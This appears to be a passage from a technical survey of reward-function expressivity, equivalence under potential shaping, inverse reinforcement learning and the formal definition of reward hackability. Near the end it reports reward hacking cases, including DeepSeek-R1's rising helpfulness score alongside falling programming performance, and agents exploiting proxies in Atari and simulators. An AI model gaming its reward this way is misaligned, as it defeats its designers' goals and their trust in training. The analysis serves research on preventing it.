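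They also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set differed more from one another. The experiment shows that failures aren't confined to contrived cases. Because the sets were random, it doesn't show how often failures occur in tasks that people want done.

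### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of tasks. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over histories. Each policy produces a lottery for every history length. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some length onward, they always prefer the first policy's lottery to the second's. This rules out any preference between policies that differ only in states neither one reaches, because their lotteries are identical.

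The lottery pA + (1 − p)C runs A with probability p and C otherwise. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
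- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

Together, the first four hold exactly when some utility function u ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The fifth then makes the utility a discounted sum. As a statement about preferences, it requires indifference between two lotteries. One gives t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and the other gives t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). The indifference becomes

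u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A),

which has the same form as the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward function expresses it, and they have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their discount factor can vary from step to step, however. A designer who must work with one fixed γ can express fewer preferences.

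### Preferences with gaps or cycles

Completeness requires that any two options be either ranked or tied. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement for that pair, but someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared does not. A reward function can respect every comparison the second person makes, but it also ranks the pairs they left open. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable goals. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution produces incomparable outcomes all the time, since nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. Their argument concerns biological agents and does not affect the theorem.

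Pooling several people's judgements can easily produce cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity, even when each person's own ranking is transitive. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds of people then prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses these proportions to show that a reward learned from pooled comparisons can't match all three majority preferences, however finely the model distinguishes the answers. The three reward differences around the cycle must add up to 0, so they can't all be positive.

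### Constraints and priorities

Designers often want to maximize one quantity while limiting another. For example, they might want a high value under R1, provided that the visit counts for staying put sum to at least 1 out of a total of 2. In effect, the agent may spend at most half its time moving.

| Policy | J under R1 | Count for staying | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
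| π01 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| π11 | 3 | 1.5 | yes |
| π10 | 5 | 0 | no |

The designer prefers π00 to π10, because π10 breaks the condition. Suppose a coin toss before the start decides between the chosen policy and π01. Mixing π00 with π01 gives a value of 1. Mixing π10 with π01 gives a value of 3 and a count for staying of exactly 1, which is allowed. The designer therefore prefers the mixture with π10, and this reversal violates independence.

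Even when only the four deterministic policies are compared, no reward function gives this ranking. The ranking puts π11 first, π00 and π01 tied below it, and π10 last. But if π00 and π01 tie and π11 beats them, the equation for J(π10) puts π10 above all three. The best policy that meets the condition is a random one that always moves from state 0 and moves from state 1 with probability 0.25. Its value under R1 is 11/3, compared with 3 for the best deterministic policy that meets the condition. An ordinary reward function always has an optimal deterministic policy, so at best it can make this random policy tie with π11 and π10.

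Skalse and Abate consider a designer with several reward functions and some rule for combining their values into one ranking of policies. They prove that a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if it is a weighted sum of the originals. For example, a designer might rank policies by the lower of their values under R1 and R2. π00 and π11 then each score 1, but a coin toss between them scores 2, because its value is 2 under each reward function. No single reward function can reproduce this ranking, because under a single reward function the value of a mixture never exceeds the values of both policies in it.

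Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose R1 comes first and R2 only breaks ties, so that π11 is better than π00, which is better than π01. A lottery between π11 and π01 is better than π00 if π11 has any chance, and worse otherwise, so no probability makes the lottery exactly as good as π00. The weighted sum R1 + 0.1 · R2 orders the four deterministic policies correctly but fails on randomised ones. For example, one randomised policy has a value of 3 under both R1 and R2, and another has 3.02 under R1 and 2 under R2. The priority rule ranks the second higher, but the weighted sum ranks the first higher, by 3.3 to 3.22. With a smaller positive weight on R2, the sum still fails on pairs of policies whose values under R1 are closer together.

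Such rules are called lexicographic because they compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary compares words. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that dropping continuity while keeping the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leads to exactly this kind of utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends his result to sequential decisions. Each event has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. Lower-priority entries can depend on higher-priority ones, but not the reverse.

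Their main application is an axiom called Safety First, which posits an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough, the first for safety and the second for ordinary reward. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, which is not true of constrained problems. But the resulting rule gives up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk, which may be hard to accept where no policy is perfectly safe.

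### Aversion to risk

A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the return produces this preference, since the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. The preference satisfies the first four axioms but breaks temporal γ-indifference. If the agent has already earned 100, then without discounting the certain option scores √105 = 10.25 and the gamble averages 10.27. The earlier reward reverses the choice, but the axiom allows an earlier step only to shrink or erase a difference.

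Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one's return equals a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. So in general, no reward function has a return equal to the square root of another's. The same result rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic). In a particular environment many sequences are impossible, so a suitable reward function may exist, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and it may not work in another one.

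### What memory recovers

The usual reply to these results is that the reward function has too little information. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the extended abstract of the 2021 paper, suggests using the algorithm to detect when a description of the state is insufficient for the task. If the first four axioms hold, a reward that depends on history always exists, because the reward at each step can be defined as the change in utility from that step. For the square-root preference, the agent only has to remember its total so far. A reward of 11 then counts as 3.32 when the total is 0 and as 0.54 when the total is already 100.

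A reward with memory can also express the task of settling in one state. Suppose the reward is 1 for moving on the first step and −1 for moving on any later step. Then π00 and π11 have a value of 0.5, while π01 and π10 have a value of 0. This reward depends on only one extra fact, whether the first step has passed, and adding that fact to the state makes the reward Markov again.

But the larger state also allows new policies. From either starting state, an agent that knows whether the first step has passed can move once and then stay put, for a value of 1. This is now the best policy, and it isn't one of the two that the designer called acceptable. After adding memory, the designer therefore has to check the preference again on the larger set of policies.

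The other drawback of defining rewards on whole histories is the number of histories. The two-state example has 4 state-action pairs but 2,048 different ten-step histories. Abel and colleagues leave such rewards aside partly because learning becomes harder as histories grow longer. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them. A reward machine is a compromise that adds a small, fixed set of memory states to the reward function.

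More memory cannot help a reward function express a preference that violates independence or continuity, because the designer still averages over runs, and averages obey both axioms. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further 0 or 1. The designer scores each plan by the mean of the total minus three times its variance. The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, which guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. Always choosing 1 scores 0.75. They attribute the difficulty of expressing this preference with a reward to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does let a reward function pick out the best plan, but it cannot let one express the full ranking of lotteries, because the variance penalty also violates independence. If a coin toss replaces each plan half the time with a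 certain total of 2, the plan of choosing the opposite scores 0.75 and always choosing 1 scores 1.19, which reverses their order.

The alternative for such preferences is to stop using a single expected total as the objective. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive problems. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings they can produce. Several of them, including reward machines and long-run average reward, can each express a task that the others cannot. The most general ones can express everything the less general ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general.

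### One reward function for several environments

A task can also depend on what the agent could do, whether or not it does so. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them, but a different environment needs a different list. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable ordinary reward function in any given environment, but that no ordinary reward function works in all environments unless the dependence on what is possible makes no difference to the ranking of policies.

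Abel and colleagues found a related limit for ordinary tasks. There may be no single reward function that expresses a task in several environments, even if the task can be expressed in each of them separately. Their algorithm can search for a shared reward function, but only if the designer can list the environments where the agent will operate.

### Reward as a notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho describe reward functions as a language. The rewards are its syntax, and the preference over policies that they induce is their meaning. A reward of 7 has a meaning only together with the other rewards and a rule for combining them, such as a discounted sum. R1 ties π00 and π01 at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.9, so its meaning differs between these discount factors.

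On this view, the theorem about acceptable sets describes the limits of what one language can express. Some finite environments have no inexpressible set, although Abel and Ho's informal restatement implies that they all do. With a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set. More broadly, they argue that languages for goals differ in convenience as well as in range. Markov rewards can express less than constraints or strict priorities, but they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind most planning and learning algorithms. Different reward tables can also have the same meaning, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event.

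## When two reward functions are equivalent

Doubling every entry of R1 doesn't change the ranking of policies, and neither does adding 1 to every entry. Many different reward tables are therefore equivalent, but how many depends on the definition of equivalence. A weak definition requires two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. A stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

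R1 and R2 meet only the weak standard because both rank π10 first but rank π00 and π11 in opposite orders. Hackability describes such conflicts. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every environment has reward functions with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings, unless it has only one state and two actions.

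### Three changes that preserve the ordering

**Positive scaling.** Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's value by c, so the ordering of policies stays the same. A negative constant reverses the ordering, and c = 0 gives every policy the same value.

**Potential shaping.** Choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward function with

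R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the added rewards, with their discounts, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Every term except the first and last potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, and the sum "telescopes" to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. The return of the whole trajectory is therefore G′ = G − Φ(s₀), and averaging over trajectories gives

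J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

A policy has no influence over where the process starts, so every policy loses the same amount. Here is R1 after shaping with Φ(0) = 2 and Φ(1) = 0:

| State and action | R1 | Added reward | Shaped R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 0, action 0 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| state 0, action 1 | 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| state 1, action 0 | 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 |
| state 1, action 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

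The average starting potential is 1, and the values of π00, π01, π11 and π10 fall from 1, 1, 3 and 5 to 0, 0, 2 and 4. The largest reward in R1 is for moving to state 1, whereas in the shaped table it is for moving to state 0. The two tables rank every policy identically, which a reader comparing them would probably not guess.

Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse. If the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on all trajectories from some state, including trajectories that are impossible in the environment, then the reward functions differ by potential shaping.

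**Redistribution over next states.** When an action can lead to several states, a designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the average. For the can-collecting robot searching on a low battery, rewards of 2.1 and −3.9 have the same average as the original 2 and −3. Replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average R(s, a) is also a redistribution, as is any change to the reward for a transition with probability 0.

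### The equivalence theorem

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions induce the same ordering of all stationary policies exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) rely on this theorem in *STARC* when they convert reward functions to a canonical form before measuring the distance between them.

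We have seen that the three changes are sufficient. To see why they are necessary, recall that a reward function's value is linear over the polytope of visit counts. If two non-trivial reward functions order all the points of the polytope in the same way, their values must increase in the same direction, so one's values are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. We still need to find the tables that give every policy the same value, since these are the ones we can add without changing the ordering.

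A table R(s, a) has |S| × |A| entries, and the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The tables that are constant over the polytope therefore form a space with |S| dimensions. Potential shaping also has |S| dimensions, one for each state's potential, so it accounts for all of these tables.

In the two-state example, four reward entries minus two potentials leave two dimensions, the same two in which the quadrilateral is drawn. Writing the rewards as R(s, a, s′) gives eight entries instead of four, but redistribution removes the extra four dimensions. Scaling then removes the length of the arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase, so only the arrow's direction is left of a non-trivial reward function.

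The remaining two numbers are easy to interpret if the potential Φ(s) is the state value under the optimal policy, which for R1 is 16/3 in state 0 and 14/3 in state 1. The shaped reward is then 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action. This shaped reward is called the optimal advantage function, and it measures how much each mistake reduces the return. Since π10 is optimal under all three reward functions, the only mistakes are staying in state 0 and staying in state 1.

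| Reward function | Cost of staying in 0 | Cost of staying in 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| R2 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 0.5 |
| R3 | 14/3 | 4/3 | 3.5 |

π10 is the only optimal policy whenever both costs are positive, whatever their sizes. The ordering of all policies depends on the ratio of the costs, so no two of R1, R2 and R3 are equivalent. Skalse and Abate characterise the weak standard for any environment in a similar way. To build a reward function with the same optimal policies as a given one, choose any numbers as the new state values. Then give each optimal action the average reward that satisfies the Bellman equation, and give every other action less.

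The theorem concerns the ordering of all stationary policies, not just the deterministic ones. The table [0, 4; 2, 2] has a cost ratio of 5, yet it orders the four deterministic policies exactly as R3 does. The two tables differ in how they rank π01 against a policy that moves from state 0 with probability 0.08 and from state 1 with probability 7/15. That policy has a value of 2.1 under R3 and 1.9 under the other table, while π01 has a value of 2 under both.

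### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Potential shaping began as a way to speed up learning. An agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only for completing the task, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, but these can change the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it, because it gained reward on each approach and lost none by moving away.

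In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which introduced potential shaping and proved a theorem about it. Let F(s, a, s′) be the reward that the designer adds. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for every transition function and every original reward function.
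- Necessity: if F does not have this form, then there are some transition function and some original reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

The necessity half concerns what a designer can guarantee without knowing the environment or the original rewards, so an addition that does not come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular case. For example, F = [1, −1; 1, −1], the difference between R2 and R1, gives a bonus of 1 for action 0 and a penalty of 1 for action 1. No potential produces this table, because the entries for staying put would require Φ(0) = −2 and Φ(1) = 2, which would make the added reward for moving to state 1 equal to 3 instead of −1. Adding F to R1 nevertheless leaves π10 optimal. But if the original reward is 0.5 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, adding F changes the only optimal policy from π11 to π00.

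Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers all environments at once and concerns only the optimal policies, whereas the equivalence theorem covers one fixed environment and concerns the full ordering of policies. Redistribution appears in the equivalence theorem because the environment is fixed.

Both theorems assume that Φ stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that current systems often revise the added reward during training, as value estimates improve or human feedback changes. The sum still telescopes if each added reward uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old potential for the state it leaves. Using the same potential for both states breaks the cancellation whenever the potential changes between steps.

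### Episodes that end

The telescoping argument relied on the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinking to 0. If an episode stops after n steps, this term remains, and it depends on which state the policy reaches.

Suppose each episode in the two-state example stops after a single step. Under R1, π00 has an average return of 1 and π11 has 2. After shaping with Φ(0) = 4 and Φ(1) = 0, both policies lose the average starting potential of 2, but π00 also gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 for ending in state 0. Its average return is still 1, while that of π11 falls to 0, so shaping reverses their order. Longer episodes reduce the problem only if discounting is strong. After ten steps, the gain from ending in state 0 is about 0.004 at γ = 0.5, but 3.6 at γ = 0.99.

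Treating the end of an episode as a move to a final state with potential 0 fixes this. The last shaping term then cancels the remaining potential, so shaping again lowers every policy's expected return by exactly E[Φ(s₀)].

Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy for the same reason. Consider a maze with a reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.99. Adding 1 to the reward for each step in the maze raises the return for leaving on the first step to 2, but the return for never leaving rises to 100. The constant corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state of the maze, and an agent that stays inside never reaches a state where the potential is 0.

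### Different starting states

Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from a trajectory's return, so the change depends on the starting state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that every potential preserves the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states.

The proof in its appendix constructs a potential that reverses the order when the starting distributions differ. The potential is a positive constant in the states where the currently preferred option is more likely to start, and 0 in all others. The constant is large enough to outweigh that option's higher return. Under R1, for example, staying in state 1 forever has a return of 2, and staying in state 0 forever has a return of 0. With Φ(1) = 3 and Φ(0) = 0, the returns become −1 and 0.

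Two equivalent reward functions may agree with a person's ranking of recorded clips to different degrees if the clips start in different states. This can matter whenever people judge a reward function by how it ranks clips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* avoided the problem in its user study by taking all its clips from a setup with one fixed starting state.

Skalse and Abate note that if two reward functions order policies the same way under one starting distribution, they also do so under every other. This assumes, as before, that every state is reachable. The ordering itself can change when the starting distribution changes for all policies together.

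### New dynamics and new discount factors

Redistribution preserves averages only under one particular transition function. In the two-state example, action 0 never leads to state 1, so a reward of 100 for taking action 0 in state 0 and landing in state 1 has no effect. Suppose we add this reward to R1 and use the result in a slightly different environment, where taking action 0 in state 0 leads to state 1 one time in twenty. The average reward for taking that action is now 5 instead of 0, and the best policy changes from π10 to π00.

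A change in the discount factor can be just as damaging. If a designer shapes rewards for γ₁ but the agent uses γ₂, the added reward is

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless, but the last term rewards the agent for arriving in certain states. With γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.6, Φ(0) = −100 and Φ(1) = 0, the last term is a bonus of 10 for every arrival in state 0. When this shaping is added to R1, π00 is again the best policy.

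Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are always possible. If we know a reward function only up to redistribution under one transition function, we cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies under any other transition function, however similar. Likewise, if we know it only up to potential shaping, we cannot guarantee them under a new discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. In both cases, some of the indistinguishable reward functions are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. These are worst cases, in which the part of the reward that doesn't affect the ordering of policies in the first environment is large enough to outweigh the rest in the new one. A reward function with modest entries may transfer well, but we cannot tell whether it will from the ordering it induces in the first environment.

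### Rewarding a state for its usefulness

Shaping with state values as the potential gives an agent information about how useful each state is without changing the task. Marklund and colleagues show that adding a state's value directly to its reward can instead produce the worst possible behaviour. They call this error conflating instrumental goals, which are means to an end, with terminal goals, which are ends in themselves.

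Their example has three states. The agent receives 0 per step in the "common state", −1 in the "instrumental goal" and a large reward M in the "terminal goal". It can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

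The best policy always tries to move, and its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 20 and ε = 0.02, this is about 0.37. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is M/20, or 1 here, and the other rewards are correct. Staying at the instrumental goal has an average proxy reward of 1, whereas always moving has only 0.40 because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Maximising the proxy therefore leads to the policy with the lowest true reward.

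Marklund and colleagues consider proxies of the form (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, the proxy's optimal policy has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The threshold for β is roughly ε + 1/M, so with M = 20 and ε = 0.02, a proxy that is 92% reward and 8% value is enough to produce this result.

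Adding V(s) to the reward gives the agent more reward at every step it stays at an instrumental goal. Potential shaping avoids this because it rewards changes in value. Without discounting, the added reward is V(s′) − V(s), which is 0 when the agent stays where it is. The agent gains reward when it reaches the instrumental goal, and it must lose the same amount before it can gain that reward again.

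Conflation can also arise when an algorithm learns the reward function from human choices. A person choosing between two short clips may consider where each clip ends as well as what happens in it. Standard algorithms treat the choice as depending only on the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way between single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In their example, optimising that reward leads to an average of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.02, this threshold is only about 1.02.

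The proofs that the agent ends up with the worst policy apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They point to a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there. As in the three-state example, the agent could not return to the real goal, because the game ended on completion, but it could stay in a promising state indefinitely.

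Even the optimal advantage function, a correctly shaped reward, may be fragile as a learning target. Marklund and colleagues cite Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024), who note that it preserves the optimal policies when it is exact. In a set of episodic tasks, however, agents trained on learned approximations of it performed poorly.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so at best one can recover a set of them. The size of this set depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

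An optimal agent's behaviour reveals the least about its reward function. In the two-state example, the agent always moves, whether its reward function is R1, R2 or R3. Watching it for longer would not help distinguish them, because its behaviour shows only that staying is worse than moving in both states.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than an optimal agent does, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(b · Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s, and b measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. With b = 1 and R1 as its reward function, the agent moves from state 0 with probability 0.94 and from state 1 with probability 0.79. From these probabilities, an observer can calculate the difference in Q between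 the two actions in each state, 8/3 in state 0 and 4/3 in state 1, and so recover the full ordering of policies. The two potentials remain unknown, because an agent with the shaped table [−1, 1; 3, 1] would behave in the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove in general that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. If b is unknown, the policy still determines the ordering but not the scale, since doubling b has the same effect as doubling every reward. They show that a wrong value of b is the only error in this model of behaviour that is certain to leave the inferred ordering correct.

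The same ambiguity remains if the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, or entropy. Economists have long used a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which people maximise their rewards plus random shocks that the observer can't see. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models predict the same behaviour when the shocks have a particular distribution and the entropy bonus has a matching weight, so we couldn't tell which model was correct from any amount of data on states and actions.

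Most of these results assume finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results to much more general spaces, for agents with an entropy bonus and a fixed number of steps. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error depends on how strongly each direction in the space of weights affects the fit to behaviour. It ignores directions that behaviour cannot reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce the uncertainty in those directions.

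Resolving the remaining ambiguity requires other information. Observing the agent in several environments can help, as Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. Another option is an "anchor action" whose reward the observer already knows in every state, an idea Kang traces to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that the reward for staying is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Potential shaping would change these rewards by −0.5 · Φ(0) and −0.5 · Φ(1), so both potentials must be 0. If b is also known, only R1 fits the observed behaviour.

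## What it means for two reward functions to be hackable

DeepSeek reports a case of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on training the language model R1 to reason. Part of R1's reward came from a second model, trained on ranked answers to score helpfulness. During training with this score, the reward rose while performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell. According to DeepSeek, if the scoring model has systematic biases, training can produce answers that score highly but that people would not prefer.

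Two snapshots of the model are enough to describe the conflict. The later snapshot has a higher helpfulness score but is worse at programming than the earlier one. DeepSeek wanted more than programming ability, so this decline doesn't prove that the later snapshot was worse overall. If it was worse overall, the helpfulness score and the true reward function ranked the two snapshots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues base their definition of hackability on this kind of reversal.

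### The definition

Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable relative to a policy set Π and an environment if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) < J(π′) under R, and J(π) > J(π′) under R′.

Two reward functions are unhackable if they are not hackable. If R is the true reward function and R′ the proxy, this means that no change of policy within the policy set Π raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

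The four deterministic policies of the two-state example form six pairs. Here are their values under R1 and R2:

| Pair | Values under R1 | Values under R2 | Opposite ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π00 and π01 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | no, R1 ties them |
| π00 and π11 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | yes |
| π00 and π10 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | no |
| π01 and π11 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | no, R2 ties them |
| π01 and π10 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | no |
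| π11 and π10 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 5 | no |

A single reversal is enough for hackability, so R1 and R2 are hackable on this set. R1 and R3 are unhackable on it, because R3's ranking differs from R1's only in breaking R1's tie between π00 and π01. R2 and R3 are hackable, since R2 ranks π00 above both π01 and π11 and R3 ranks it below both.

### Why every pair of policies counts

R1 and R2 would pass a weaker test that compared only the best policies. The definition covers every pair of policies because training may pass through policies that aren't the best, or stop at one of them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 and Pan and colleagues in 2022 in which the proxy and true rewards first rose together, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

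Better optimisation can also produce behaviour that nobody had thought to check. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and it learned to cartwheel. Cartwheeling beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who had compared a proxy with the true reward only on ordinary running would not know how the two rank cartwheels.

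Restricting the definition to training runs in which the proxy value rises at every step does not relax it, because any reversed pair of policies is already such a run, starting at the policy with the lower proxy value and ending at the other.

### Why the environment and the policy set matter

With the same reward tables, R1 and R3 are unhackable on the four deterministic policies when the environment's discount factor γ is 0.5, but hackable when γ is 0.25. At the lower discount factor, π00 still has a value of 1 under both reward functions, but π01 now has a value of 0.67 under R1 and 1.33 under R3, so R1 and R3 rank these two policies in opposite orders.

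Adding policies to the set can create reversals but never removes any. For example, with γ = 0.5 again, a policy that moves from state 0 with probability 0.6 and from state 1 with probability 0.5 has value 3.29 under R1 and 5.52 under R3, while π11 has values 3 and 6. The new policy is better than π11 under R1 but worse under R3, so R1 and R3 are hackable once it is added to the set.

Shrinking the set of policies can make a hackable pair of reward functions unhackable. For example, R1 and R2 are unhackable on the set containing only π00 and π10. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of Skalse and colleagues "canonical" but "particularly strict", and applies it to a set of two policies: the best policy under a corrected proxy and a reference policy. Unhackability on this set means that if the first policy has the higher proxy value,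 its true value is at least as high as the reference policy's. This does not guarantee anything about the other policies encountered during training.

The definition also works with the roles of reward and environment exchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* fixes the reward function and compares two transition functions, such as the real one and an agent's learned model. It calls them exploitable if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite ways. Every exploitable pair of transition functions yields a hackable pair of reward functions. One is the original reward function, and the other is a reward table equal to the worse policy's visit counts minus the better policy's, where both the counts and the ranking come from the real environment. This table ranks the two policies the wrong way round. The converse fails, for example, when the reward depends only on the action and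 no policy in the set depends on the state. A wrong transition function then has no effect on any policy's value, but two reward functions can still rank policies in opposite ways.

### Ties, symmetry and transitivity

Because only strict reversals count, an unhackable proxy may assign equal value to policies whose true values differ. Simplification is a special case that allows these ties but not the reverse, where the true values are equal and the proxy values differ. If R3 is the true reward function and R1 the proxy, training could drift from π01 to π00 without any change in proxy value, while the true value falls from 2 to 1. In the extreme case, a constant proxy is unhackable with every reward function, but training on it could end at any policy. Unhackability guarantees only that the true value won't fall when the proxy value rises.

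The definition is symmetric in the two reward functions, because exchanging the names of π and π′ exchanges the two inequalities. It therefore makes no difference which reward function is the proxy. This symmetry may seem odd in a definition meant to describe proxies, and it is the source of the main objection to the definition.

Unhackability is not transitive. R1 is unhackable with a constant reward function, and the constant is unhackable with R2, but R1 and R2 are hackable. Transitivity can also fail without constant reward functions. On the four deterministic policies, R1 is unhackable with R3 and also with the weighted sum R1 + 0.1 · R2. But R3 and the weighted sum rank π00 and π01, which are tied under R1, in opposite orders, so they are hackable with each other. A designer who replaces a proxy several times, checking each version only against the one before, can therefore end up with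 a proxy that is hackable with the original.

### A cleaning robot

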